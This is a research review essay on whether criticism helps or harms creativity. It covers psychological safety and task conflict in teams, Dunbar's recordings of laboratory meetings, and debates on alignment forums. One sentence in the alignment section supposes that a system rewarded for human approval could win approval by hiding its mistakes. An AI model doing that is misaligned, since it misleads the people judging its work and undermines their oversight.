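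Feedback from artificial intelligence could help test how much the critic matters. If people respond badly to criticism because they fear what the critic thinks of them, the same comments might do less harm when they come from a machine. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) similarly draw on feedback intervention theory in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* to suggest that AI might keep students' attention on the task by avoiding emotionally charged responses, while a human might motivate them by creating a personal connection.

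A meta-analysis of 41 studies with 4,813 students compared feedback from AI with feedback from people. Students who received AI feedback performed slightly better (g = 0.25, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60), while students' opinions slightly favored human feedback (−0.20). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback may be as effective as human feedback. The data are also compatible with a moderate advantage for AI, and results varied widely between studies. The estimate is probably out of date, since the journal received the paper in May 2024 and many of the studies must have used systems far weaker than current ones.

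The bigger problem for research on criticism is that AI and human critics wrote different comments. In one study that Kaliisa and colleagues describe, ChatGPT gave more feedback on students' essays than their teachers did, including more directions and praise, while the teachers more often gave information and asked questions. Any difference in the students' later work could come from the content of the feedback or from its source. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give students identical criticism and tell some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

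## Studies of psychological safety and disagreement in working teams

In most experiments on criticism, the participants meet only once. Members of a working team hear criticism from the same few people for months or years, and what they dare to say depends partly on how their colleagues reacted last time. Researchers who study such teams mostly use questionnaires to ask members how safe they feel and how much they disagree, then compare the answers with how well the team does. The work and the consequences of failure are real, but the researchers rarely control anything, so it is hard to tell causes from effects.

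### Safety is not the absence of criticism

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gives the usual definition of psychological safety, a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Asking for help or admitting an error is risky because it can make someone look incompetent to people who influence promotions. In a safe team, members are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up.

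In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson found that members of some teams discussed medication errors openly and looked for ways to prevent them, while members of others kept quiet. A nurse in one team said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, so you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said that making a mistake there got you put on trial.

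Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from permissiveness, constant cheerfulness, and cohesiveness. Members of a cohesive group may be unwilling to disagree with one another. A team whose members never criticize each other may be very comfortable or very frightened, and counting critical remarks wouldn't reveal which. Osborn's rule against criticism protects people who propose ideas. Psychological safety also protects critics, and someone who sees a flaw in the boss's plan may need that protection more than someone with a wild idea.

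Safety may also make criticism easier to accept. *Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024), an evidence review written for a British association of personnel managers, describes a study in which physicians who felt safer were more likely to accept corrective feedback from their peers.

Edmondson's questionnaire asks team members to rate the accuracy of seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." The researcher averages their answers, after reversing the scores for negative statements, such as that the team often holds mistakes against people. The average is meaningful only if members broadly agree, because it is meant to measure a belief the team shares.

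### Edmondson's 51 teams

Edmondson tested her theory in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. According to a summary by the website Psych Safety, 427 team members took part, and managers outside the teams rated their performance.

Edmondson expected safety to improve performance indirectly, by making members more willing to seek feedback, share information, talk about errors and experiment. She calls these activities learning behavior. They take time, but they help a team find out what it is doing wrong.

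The results fit this theory. Members of safer teams engaged in more learning behavior, and teams with more learning behavior performed better. Learning behavior statistically accounted for the association between safety and performance. Members' confidence in their team's ability was not associated with learning behavior once Edmondson controlled for safety, which makes it less likely that the safety scores only reflected general optimism about the team.

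People outside the teams rated their performance, which avoids one source of bias, but the association between safety and learning behavior is harder to interpret because the two measures overlap. The safety scale includes a statement that members can bring up problems, and talking about errors counts as learning behavior, so some association follows from the definitions.

The study also can't show that safety came first. Performing well may make a team's members feel safe and make it easier for them to discuss the occasional error. With only 51 teams, any correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction. Edmondson was interested in learning, so she didn't measure the number or originality of the teams' ideas.

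### Safety has a weaker link with creativity than with learning

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined data from 136 samples, which included more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table shows the average correlation between psychological safety and each outcome. Some studies compared individuals, and others compared whole teams.

| Outcome | Individuals | Teams |
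|---|---|---|
| Creativity | .13 | .29 |
| Task performance | .43 | .29 |
| Information sharing | .52 | .50 |
| Learning behavior | .62 | .52 |
| Satisfaction | .53 | .69 |

These figures include a correction for measurement error, so they estimate the correlations researchers would find with perfectly reliable questionnaires. Unreliable questionnaires weaken correlations, so Frazier and colleagues divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, the uncorrected correlation between safety and creativity in teams was .24. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected value is .24 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = .30, close to the .29 in the table.

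Among individuals, psychological safety shares 38 percent of its variation with learning behavior but less than 2 percent with creativity. Among teams, it shares about 8 percent with creativity, but that estimate comes from only eight samples. The true average correlation for teams could plausibly be anywhere from .14 to .44, which is about 2 to 19 percent of shared variation. Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference between individuals and teams, so these data don't show that safety matters more for a team's creativity than for a person's.

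The weaker association with creativity makes sense if fear is only one of several obstacles to having ideas. Someone who feels safe can easily ask for help but may still lack an original idea. Similarly, in Wöllner and colleagues' second experiment, anonymity made students less apprehensive but didn't make their ideas more novel.

The figure of .43 for individual performance is probably too high. The correlation was .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones. It was .40 when someone judged the person's performance and .07 when researchers used an objective measure. Four samples from countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty also had a large influence, with an average correlation of .78. The average for 13 samples from other countries was .29, the same as the overall figure for teams.

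The result for teams appears more solid. It was almost the same whether researchers measured team performance objectively or subjectively, and it did not differ significantly between published and unpublished studies. A correlation of .29 would be large enough to matter if psychological safety caused the better performance.

### Safety and a shared goal

An older meta-analysis suggests that shared goals matter more for new ideas than safety does. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) combined 104 studies of creativity and innovation. Participative safety, meaning that members take part in decisions and feel able to make suggestions without being attacked, had a corrected correlation of .15 with innovation. The correlation for vision, meaning that members share clear goals they value, was .49.

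By these figures, participative safety shares about 2 percent of its variation with innovation, and vision about 24 percent. This may be because a team can be friendly and safe without having any reason to do something new. Litchfield and colleagues' results with novelty goals are consistent with this explanation.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, because participative safety isn't quite the same as psychological safety and .15 lies just inside the plausible range that Frazier and colleagues give for team creativity. Both suggest that safety is at most moderately associated with creativity.

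Vision's large lead over safety may be partly an artifact of self-ratings. Hülsheger and colleagues found that team characteristics correlated considerably more strongly with innovation when people rated their own innovation than when researchers used independent ratings or objective criteria. Members who think their team is innovative may conclude that it must have had a clear vision. Even if vision does matter more, a team may also need safety, because people who share a goal still have to be willing to say that the current plan won't reach it.

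### Why the correlations may mislead

Capezio and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of psychological safety. Most were surveys that measured everything at one time, and the reviewers graded these D, the lowest grade on a scale that starts at AA. Only eight studies received a B or better. The reviewers warn that some supposed results of safety, such as team cohesion and helping behavior, may instead be among its causes.

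Success could also make team members feel safe. When a team has just won a large contract, nobody is looking for someone to blame, so its members can admit mistakes with little risk. After a failure, someone who admits a mistake might lose a promotion. In a survey taken after either event, safety and performance would be correlated even if safety had contributed nothing. A good manager could produce the same correlation by making people feel safe and hiring capable staff.

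Another problem arises when the same person rates both safety and performance. Suppose that how much people like their job in general accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating. The two ratings would then have a correlation of .20 even if safety and performance were unrelated.

Frazier and colleagues report a correlation of .86 between individuals' psychological safety and how much their work depends on that of others. That is suspiciously high, since interdependence is largely a matter of how a company organizes jobs, and people's general attitudes may have inflated it. The correlation also comes from only five samples, and the figure for teams was .40. General attitudes may also explain some of the association between safety and satisfaction, which averaged .54 when researchers measured both at the same time but .25 when they measured them at different times.

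The questionnaires used to measure psychological safety are popular but have not been well tested. Liu, Ein and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, reviewed 217 studies with about 504,000 participants. Every study relied on self-reports, and more than half of the samples used Edmondson's scale. The reviewers found little evidence of reliability or validity beyond internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different questions on the same scale agree.

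Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. If k is the number of questions and r the average correlation between them, alpha is approximately kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Psych Safety gives an alpha of .82 for the seven statements in Edmondson's study, which implies an average correlation of about .39. The average alpha across the samples that Liu, Ein and colleagues reviewed was .81.

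An alpha of .82 is respectable, but it only shows that the answers are correlated. Seven questions about how much people like their colleagues could have the same alpha. To show that the scale measures safety, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether members of high-scoring teams report a larger share of the errors an observer has recorded. This would be especially useful because people in a frightened team may be afraid to say so on a company survey.

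Only six of the 217 studies reported whether people gave similar answers when they took the questionnaire again. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from .27 to .98. A low correlation might mean that the scale is unreliable, or that the team's psychological safety changed in the meantime.

### Does disagreement help?

If psychological safety helps because it lets people object, teams with more disagreement should do better. Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from personal conflict. Task conflict, like minority dissent, doesn't always involve criticism.

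A 2003 meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart found a strong negative association between task conflict and team performance. In *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found that the association was close to zero on average.

As with brainstorming groups, the average may combine benefits in some teams with harm in others. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict was more favorably associated with performance in studies where it was less closely tied to personal friction. This suggests that objections do most harm when people take them personally or use them to continue a quarrel. The association was also more favorable among top management teams, and when researchers measured financial performance or decision quality instead of overall performance.

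These comparisons between studies are limited because the studies also differed in many other ways. Top managers, for instance, often face decisions with no obvious answer, so disagreement may help them because of the problems they work on rather than their rank. Poor performance may also cause arguments. Members of a late project have more to disagree about, and a survey could make it seem that the disagreement caused the delay.

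In *Task Conflict and Team Creativity* (2010), Jiing-Lih Farh, Cynthia Lee and Crystal Farh studied creativity itself, rather than performance, in 71 information technology project teams in the greater China region. They expected teams with a moderate level of conflict to be the most creative. With too little conflict, members would have no reason to question their first idea, and with too much, they would be too busy arguing to develop any idea.

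Researchers add a squared term to their models because a straight line can't represent creativity that rises and then falls as conflict increases. If C is the amount of conflict, they estimate creativity as a + bC − dC². When b and d are both positive, creativity peaks at C = b / (2d).

Farh and colleagues found that teams were most creative at moderate levels of task conflict. The pattern was strongest early in a project, and task conflict had no association with creativity in later phases. That seems reasonable, because a team that has chosen its approach has less use for a competing one.

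This timing is compatible with Osborn's advice that criticism should come late. He was thinking about the stages of a single problem-solving process, in which a meeting might postpone criticism for half an hour, whereas an early phase of a software project can last weeks. A team could spend a morning collecting ideas without criticism, argue about them in the afternoon, and still count as having moderate conflict early in the project.

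"Moderate" is also hard to apply as advice, because it means moderate compared with the other teams in the study, and a manager can't know where her own team would fall on that scale. Detecting a curve with 71 teams is difficult, because a few teams with unusually little or frequent conflict can determine its shape.

### Disagreement in safe and unsafe teams

Bret Bradley and colleagues studied 117 project teams in *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams* (2012) to test whether the effect of task conflict depends on psychological safety. Teams with more task conflict performed better when psychological safety was high, but not when it was low.

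Researchers test such a pattern by including an interaction term, eCS, in the model performance = a + bC + cS + eCS, where C is conflict and S is safety. One additional point of conflict changes estimated performance by b + eS, so its effect depends on how safe the team is. In a made-up example where b is −0.5 and e is 0.1, an extra point of conflict would lower performance by 0.3 in a team with a safety score of 2, but raise it by 0.1 in a team with a score of 6.

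The finding fits Edmondson's theory, in which safety helps because it lets people take risks. It also agrees with the results on minority dissent, which was most strongly associated with innovation in teams whose members took part in decisions. In an unsafe team, people may defend themselves against an objection instead of considering it, so the team goes through an unpleasant argument and learns little.

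However, teams with the same conflict score might be disagreeing in different ways. Members of a safe team may report a lot of disagreement because they discuss every plan thoroughly. Members of an unsafe team might avoid disagreeing until they lose their tempers, and report those outbursts. If so, safe teams might do better because they have better kinds of disagreement, and making people feel safer during an existing quarrel would not make it productive. Researchers could test this by recording meetings, as Curhan and colleagues did, and comparing how teams respond to similar objections.

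### Too much safety

Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli argue in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023) that the benefits of psychological safety depend on the type of work. In jobs that consist largely of standard tasks, they found that performance rose with psychological safety up to a point and then declined. The decline was weaker where employees felt collectively accountable for results.

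Edmondson had anticipated part of this in 1999. Learning behavior takes time and may lead nowhere, so she expected it could reduce efficiency in highly repetitive work that needs little improvement. An employee who processes invoices may gain nothing from experimenting with a new method every week. She added that even teams with routine work need some learning behavior, such as occasionally improving their procedures.

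Eldor and colleagues studied routine performance, and original ideas do not come from following a standard procedure, so their result is a poor reason to make researchers or designers feel less safe. It is a better reason not to treat a high safety score as a goal in itself. The role of accountability also supports Edmondson's distinction between safety and permissiveness, since people can feel free to admit an error and still have to correct it.

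### A trial in a large company

To show that a company can influence psychological safety, researchers have to change something in some teams and not in others. Leaders' behavior is an obvious thing to change first. Gonzalez, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *An Umbrella Review of Relational Enablers of Psychological Safety*, combined 11 earlier reviews and identified it as one of four groups of factors that support safety, along with team dynamics, relationships such as trust, and members' individual abilities and beliefs. But the reviews that assessed the quality of their studies mostly rated it as fair.

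Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) report a much stronger test in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*. They randomly divided about 1,000 teams at Sandoz, then part of the pharmaceutical company Novartis, into three groups. The teams had more than 7,000 employees, many of them in drug development or sales, in over 65 countries.

In two of the groups, managers received an e-mail asking them to meet each team member individually every week for six weeks, along with a one-page guide and two reminders. The guides differed:

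- In the "needs" group, the guide told managers to talk about what mattered to the employee as a person, such as career hopes, work-life balance or relationships in the team.
- In the "tasks" group, it told them to find out what was preventing the employee's best work, such as conflicting goals or technical problems, and to help remove it.

Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits. Managers in the other groups could ignore the e-mails, but the researchers compared the groups as assigned, which is the right method because managers who follow such advice are probably better managers to begin with.

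The company's regular survey measured safety with two statements, "Different perspectives are valued in my team" and "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues." Employees rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more each group's score changed than the control group's.

| | Needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Teams with the lowest third of scores at the start | +4.4 | +0.4 |
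| Middle third | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Highest third | −0.7 | −1.2 |

Across all teams, the needs guide significantly increased safety, by 0.16 standard deviations (plausible range 0.03 to 0.28). The increase from the tasks guide wasn't significant. The difference between the two was only about one point, which could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the needs guide worked better.

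The effect was modest, but the treatment was also small. In the calendar data, managers in the needs group had only about 0.3 to 0.4 more individual meetings per employee each month, compared with an average of 1.44 in the control group at the start. The teams that already felt safest also had little room to improve because their scores were above 90.

Employees in the needs group also rated their managers as more supportive and were more likely to see them as role models. This better relationship may have made them feel safer, or they may have been grateful for the attention and rated everything about the team slightly higher.

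The results of a separate survey about the whole company make the second possibility hard to dismiss. It included the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences," which is closer to Edmondson's definition than the statement about valuing different perspectives, yet neither guide significantly changed the answers. Castro and colleagues conclude that people felt safer within their teams but not in the wider organization. The wording could also explain the difference, because the researchers asked different questions about the team and the company.

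Missing data are another concern. The main analysis covers 508 teams, about half of those in the trial, because the company supplied results only for teams with at least five responses. The response rate for the team survey fell from 76 to 62 percent. If unhappy employees in one group were more likely to stop answering, that group would appear to have become safer.

*Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, an article by the project team in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports significant increases of 12 percent for one guide and 6 percent for the other. In the 2022 paper, however, the increases amount to 2.2 and 1.0 percent of the control group's starting score, and only the first is significant.

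### From safety to ideas

For creativity, the trial's most interesting measure is what the researchers call innovativeness, which combines two statements, that the company encourages employees to find better ways of doing things and to take informed risks. In the 2022 version, scores rose by 1.0 point with the needs guide and 0.8 with the tasks guide, but neither increase was significant. In the abstract of a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues report that their interventions did improve perceived innovativeness. Both versions describe the same trial, so the result evidently depends on the analysis. The measure also reflects whether people feel encouraged to innovate, not how many ideas they had.

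A rough calculation suggests that any effect on creativity would have been small. Even if the whole correlation of .29 between safety and team creativity is causal, an increase in safety of 0.16 standard deviations would raise creativity by only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.16 × 0.29). A company would probably not notice an effect of that size, although a stronger treatment or one aimed only at the least safe teams could do more.

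Laboratory experiments have produced much larger changes in safety. Capezio and colleagues list an effect of d = 1.22 for the experiment that inspired the needs guide, in which Kim (2019) had people acknowledge participants' individuality. They also list d = 0.78 for an experiment in which leaders gave teams the goal of mastering a task. A few minutes in a new group can apparently change how safe people feel there much more than an e-mail to the manager of an established team does, perhaps because the established team's members already have years of experience to judge by.

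*Exploring an Intervention to Increase Psychological Safety on Student Engineering Design Teams* (Caruso, 2024) describes another trial, with 92 students in 22 randomly assigned teams. Half the teams spent 25 minutes on two exercises from improvised theater, "Yes, and" and "Thank you, because", while the others spent the same amount of time on different activities. Psychological safety scores afterwards didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

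With 22 teams, this trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the Sandoz trial by comparing scores afterwards would require roughly 600 teams in each group. The exercises may therefore help somewhat, or not at all.

Coutifaris and Grant's *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (2021) reports the trial that bears most directly on criticism. The researchers randomly assigned some leaders to tell their teams about criticism they had received of their own work, and others to ask their teams for feedback, which is more common advice. A year later, sharing criticism had increased psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not.

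Interviews with leaders and employees two years after the experiment suggest a reason for the difference. Leaders who asked for feedback sometimes became defensive or didn't act on it, so their openness didn't last. Leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing, and employees began to share criticism of their own work in return. Because people were explaining events long afterwards, the interviews can't establish that this caused the difference, but the randomized comparison doesn't depend on their explanation.

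Coutifaris and Grant's result shows that criticism and psychological safety can increase together. The leaders made their teams safer by showing that a person with authority could receive criticism and discuss it calmly. However, the criticism concerned the leaders, not the employees' ideas. An employee might feel much safer after hearing about the boss's faults and still find it painful when colleagues reject her proposal.

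## Observations of researchers at work and the case of AI alignment

In the 1990s, Kevin Dunbar, then a psychologist at McGill University, recorded the meetings of working scientists. The recordings captured what happens in the minutes after someone challenges a colleague's idea, which team surveys can't show.

### Laboratory meetings

*How scientists think* describes a year Dunbar spent with four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He found that many of their new ideas came up in the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others ask questions and suggest experiments. So he interviewed presenters about their hypotheses before a meeting, recorded the meeting, and interviewed them again to see what had changed. Coders divided the transcripts into roughly sentence-length statements and classified the reasoning in them.

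In one talk, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 general conclusions about how HIV works. His colleagues narrowed three of them, replaced two, expanded one and discarded one. Four of these seven changes narrowed or discarded a conclusion, which can make a theory more accurate without giving anyone a new idea. Dunbar writes that members of all the laboratories challenged one another's conclusions like this, but he gives figures only for this talk.

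Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker also compared reactions to expected and unexpected findings in four meetings of another laboratory.

| | Expected findings | Unexpected findings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 22 | 18 |
| Interactions in the group | 23 | 176 |
| Passages where the presenter built a theory on them | 33 | 161 |
| Passages where the presenter explained them away | 9 | 18 |

Unexpected findings led to almost ten interactions on average, compared with about one for expected findings. Scientists proposed new hypotheses after 12 of the 18 unexpected findings. They did so after eight of the ten that contradicted the presenter's hypothesis and four of the eight that were consistent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, also reports more new hypotheses after unexpected findings, but she apparently analyzed the same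 four meetings, so her thesis isn't independent confirmation.

Dunbar did not count how often a colleague's challenge came before a new hypothesis. His figures show that surprising results led to a lot of discussion and often to new hypotheses, but the surprise could have caused both. In a 1995 chapter, quoted in the blog post *How real science labs work* (2014), he made the stronger claim that scientists significantly change their concepts when a finding is surprising, the researcher doesn't put it down to error, and other members of the group challenge the researcher's interpretation. To test whether the challenge matters, he would have had to compare cases where colleagues challenged the interpretation of a surprising finding with similar cases where they didn't.

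One discovery he recorded shows how hard it is to isolate the role of criticism. A postdoctoral researcher had expected the immune cells behind a heart disease to go to the heart and those behind a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how this had happened, and then what the two kinds of cells had in common that let them into the heart. The group's first explanations didn't account for all the findings, so they tried again. They eventually proposed that the cells enter an organ by one mechanism and start the disease by another, where everyone had previously assumed a single mechanism.

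The questions that started this discussion weren't negative judgments. The group did go further because its first explanations failed, but several people had come up with those explanations together, which may have made them easier to give up than one person's favorite idea.

Dunbar asked the researcher four times over the next nine months how the discovery had come about, and the researcher never recalled that the group had reasoned it out together. Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories*, reports that other scientists had forgotten key steps only two days after a meeting. Researchers' own accounts of whether criticism helped them are therefore weak evidence either way.

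Dunbar's recordings also can't show that the scientists would have done worse without being challenged. He chose laboratories with a record of innovative work, and he chose the one in the table because it had produced many unexpected findings. Even there, one of the four projects he followed failed. In another laboratory, one project made minimal progress and the other didn't reach its goal. If members of every laboratory challenged one another, challenge alone can't explain which projects succeeded.

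The critics' knowledge may matter as well. According to the 1995 chapter, scientists in laboratories whose members had similar backgrounds tended to respond to problems by adjusting things like temperature and chemical concentrations. Dunbar thinks groups need members with different knowledge to find useful analogies. He also thinks brainstorming experiments underestimate groups because they bring together strangers to work on arbitrary problems. He predicted that real groups working on real problems would be more creative than individuals, but he didn't compare his scientists with others working alone.

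A presenter's status may affect who joins in the reasoning at laboratory meetings. Dama and Dunbar (1996), in *Distributed Reasoning*, compared three meetings where a graduate student presented with three where a technician did. They measured how much of the talk in each two-minute segment added to someone else's reasoning. When a student presented, how much the head of the laboratory spoke accounted for 31 percent of the variation in this measure, and how much other members spoke accounted for 21 percent. When a technician presented, the figures were 16 percent for the head and 50 percent for other members.

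Junior colleagues may feel freer to speak when the presenter ranks below them. But a remark that builds on someone's reasoning counts toward both measures that Dama and Dunbar correlated, so some association was inevitable. With only three meetings of each kind, one unusual meeting could also have produced the difference.

### Feedback on unfinished work

Scientists in laboratory meetings mostly discuss results. Harrison and Rouse (2015) studied feedback on unfinished creative work in *An Inductive Study Of Feedback Interactions Over The Course Of Creative Projects*. Over two years, they collected data on 88 feedback interactions in a modern dance group and among product designers, according to *Assessing feedback interactions in a creative setting* (2015), a Boston College press release.

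Some of these interactions led the dancers or designers to go back to old ideas and change the work thoroughly, while others led only to small refinements. Harrison says that telling people "you should do this" never led to big changes. Feedback seemed more effective when the critics first found out what the person had already tried, waited until the person admitted to being unsure, and then asked open-ended questions.

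Harrison thinks the study disproves the belief that creative people need to be spared judgment. The study is good evidence that some creative professionals regularly show one another unfinished work and can make use of the response. But much of the feedback was questions and suggestions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of negative judgments. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to a style of feedback. A choreographer who is unsure about a piece may invite questions and be ready to change a lot, while a designer with a nearly finished product may want only advice on details. Big changes also aren't necessarily improvements.

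Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effects of negative supervisory feedback on creativity*, surveyed 513 research and development employees at seven Chinese technology companies. They expected the effect of a supervisor's criticism to depend on whether employees tend to see demanding work as a challenge (a chance to grow) or a threat (a risk of loss). Employees who feel threatened would concentrate on avoiding mistakes, they reasoned, and have less attention left for unusual ideas.

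Negative feedback had almost no overall correlation with creativity (r = −.014). The margin of error is about .09 in either direction, so a strong average relationship is unlikely. As predicted, among employees who saw their job as a challenge, those who received more negative feedback focused less on avoiding mistakes, while among employees who saw it as a threat, they focused more on avoiding them. But the estimated effects of these differences in focus on creativity were only about 0.015 in either direction, too small for a manager to notice.

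The employees rated their own creativity and answered every question at the same time. The questions about challenge and threat were about the job as a whole, not the supervisor's criticism. Li and colleagues advise managers to avoid criticizing employees who feel threatened, or to wait until the end of a creative task, but effects this small are a weak basis for that advice.

### Why the question arises in AI alignment

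Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often test a proposal by looking for a way it could fail. Suppose someone suggests training a system by rewarding answers that human judges approve of. A critic may reply that the system could win approval by hiding its mistakes. If the plan was supposed to guarantee honesty, this objection defeats it, even if the training works in most cases. Rare failures also matter more if a capable system can find and exploit the exceptions.

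An idea can still be useful after a flaw defeats its guarantee. The author could add a second method for detecting hidden mistakes, or show that the training is still useful for less dangerous tasks. Osborn would expect an early objection to stop some people before they reached such a revision, while Nemeth would expect the objection to help them find it.

It can also be unclear whether an objection is fatal. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* describes a field whose researchers don't agree on what the alignment problem is. A critic may therefore reject a plan for failing to solve a problem its author wasn't trying to solve.

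### How writers in the field use the psychology

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss alignment, have used Nemeth's work to defend criticism. A 2019 post cites her color experiment as evidence that analysis makes people more creative by bringing dissent and criticism into the search for ideas. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the actors who called blue things green didn't criticize anyone's ideas. An author who receives five critical replies and no friendly ones also faces a majority, and hearing a majority made people's associations more conventional.

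Other writers favor separating idea generation from criticism. The pseudonymous alkjash, in *Babble*, describes thinking as producing many nearly random strings of words and later filtering them with a filter called Prune. *More Babble* treats Babble and Prune as independent systems that could be tested separately. This resembles Osborn's distinction between creative and judicial thinking, but alkjash arrived at it by introspection, and it concerns an individual's own thinking. Someone whose own filter is too strict might benefit from relaxing it even if other people's objections do no harm.

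*More Babble* also compares the two systems to a pair of neural networks, one that generates examples and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This comparison doesn't support withholding criticism for long, because the generator improves by learning what the other network rejects.

In *Butterfly Ideas*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand argues that very few ideas are ready for "intellectual combat" at the start, and that some promising ones are lost if friends attack them too early. She suggests telling people that an idea is a butterfly, meaning that it needs encouragement for now. The label also makes clear that people can help explore the idea without committing to agree with it or act on it.

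Van Nostrand describes attacking a friend's idea, stopping when the friend objected, and discussing the friend's goals at length instead. A week later, all her objections turned out to be right and they dropped the idea. She still valued what she had learned about her friend, but says the effort was worthwhile only because they were so close. Her example comes from a friendship rather than from research, and it doesn't show that protecting an idea makes it more likely to succeed.

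She also says she almost never discusses such ideas in public, because people online often read without paying full attention and respond to a simplified version. One commenter replied that serious groups do better, and quoted Richard Feynman's recollection of a Manhattan Project committee. Feynman recalled that the members disagreed, each adding a new consideration, and then settled on the best argument without anyone repeating himself. That committee included some of the best physicists in the world, so it may not be a good model for a comment section.

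*Alignment meta research algorithm* applies the butterfly idea to AI safety. It proposes that people switch between only adding ideas and looking for problems, say aloud when they switch, and use the next round of ideas to deal with the problems they found. The post notes that theoretical computer scientists already alternate between looking for algorithms and looking for obstacles, though less rigidly, and that no experiment has tested the stricter version. Rietzschel's results are a reason to doubt the stricter version, since the students who worked alone had more ideas when they could divide their time themselves.

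Criticism may also affect who stays in the field. *The direction I'd like to see LW moving in as a community* argues that new ideas are easier to criticize than established ones, and that criticism discourages new thinkers more. The ideas that survive would then tend to come from people who are less receptive to criticism. The author proposes gentler criticism for new ideas, which starts by assuming that each post contains the core of a good one. Criticism could plausibly harm a forum in this way, but showing that it has would require data on who leaves and why.

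Some alignment research takes place outside forums. In *Alignment Research Field Guide*, Demski presents advice that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team wrote mainly for MIRIx groups, which are local groups interested in MIRI's research. The experiments on small groups probably apply better to MIRIx meetings than to public posts.

### From the experiments to alignment research

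The experimental conditions differ from those of alignment research in several ways. Some of these differences make criticism look worse than it would be in alignment, and others make it look better. The direction of each effect is an inference, because the experimenters did not test it on alignment researchers.

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour. Someone may work on an alignment proposal for months and has time to repair the flaws that critics find, so the experiments may understate the benefits of criticism. They may also understate the harm, because a researcher who gets discouraging replies may leave the field, which then loses their later ideas, and a 20-minute session with students can't measure that loss.

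Experimenters have mostly counted ideas or rated their originality. But an alignment proposal has to be sound, and in a count of ideas, a plan with a fatal flaw counts as much as one that works. Counting therefore probably understates the value of criticism in alignment. When most plans fail, knowing why earlier ones failed also helps people decide where to look next. Similarly, the students in the egg experiment had more unusual ideas when the experimenter steered them away from common ones.

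This argument depends on critics being right. Alignment researchers disagree about the problem itself and often can't test a proposal on the future systems it is meant for. Mistaken criticism could remove good ideas along with bad ones. Alignment is also a complex task, and in Kluger and DeNisi's analysis, feedback had almost no average benefit on complex tasks.

The group experiments mostly involved peers talking face to face. On a forum, an expert may criticize a newcomer publicly and in writing, which probably does more harm than the criticism in those experiments. Kim and Kim found that negative feedback from supervisors reduced creativity, and a forum expert, though not the newcomer's boss, may influence who gets jobs and funding. Fong and colleagues found that people lost more interest when negative feedback didn't come in person. Novices also tend to want encouragement more than experts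 do.

Writing on a forum has the advantage of avoiding production blocking, because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. Critics also have time to explain exactly where a plan fails. Even if the author gives up, other readers can use the objection to revise the idea, as strangers did in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues. A harsh reply may therefore be useful to the field even if the author never responds.

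Finally, participants in most of the experiments worked on assigned problems, and many received invented feedback. Such experiments may understate both the distress of having one's own research criticized and the benefit of a real objection, which the author usually knows enough to use. Whether the benefit outweighs the distress probably depends on how specific the objection is.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) charted the growth of the alignment literature from 2012 to 2022 and collected 28,259 LessWrong posts for comparison, but an analysis of texts doesn't show how criticism affects their authors. Researchers could use forum records to check whether newcomers post less after harsh replies. Weak posts probably attract more of those replies, though, and their authors might have stopped posting anyway.

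A randomized trial would be more informative. The organizers of a research program could give half the participants written objections to their proposals immediately, and give the other half the same kind of objections after two weeks of undisturbed work. Judges who didn't know the timing could then rate the final proposals for soundness and originality. The organizers would also need to check a year later who was still working on alignment, since a critic might improve a proposal but drive its author out of the field.
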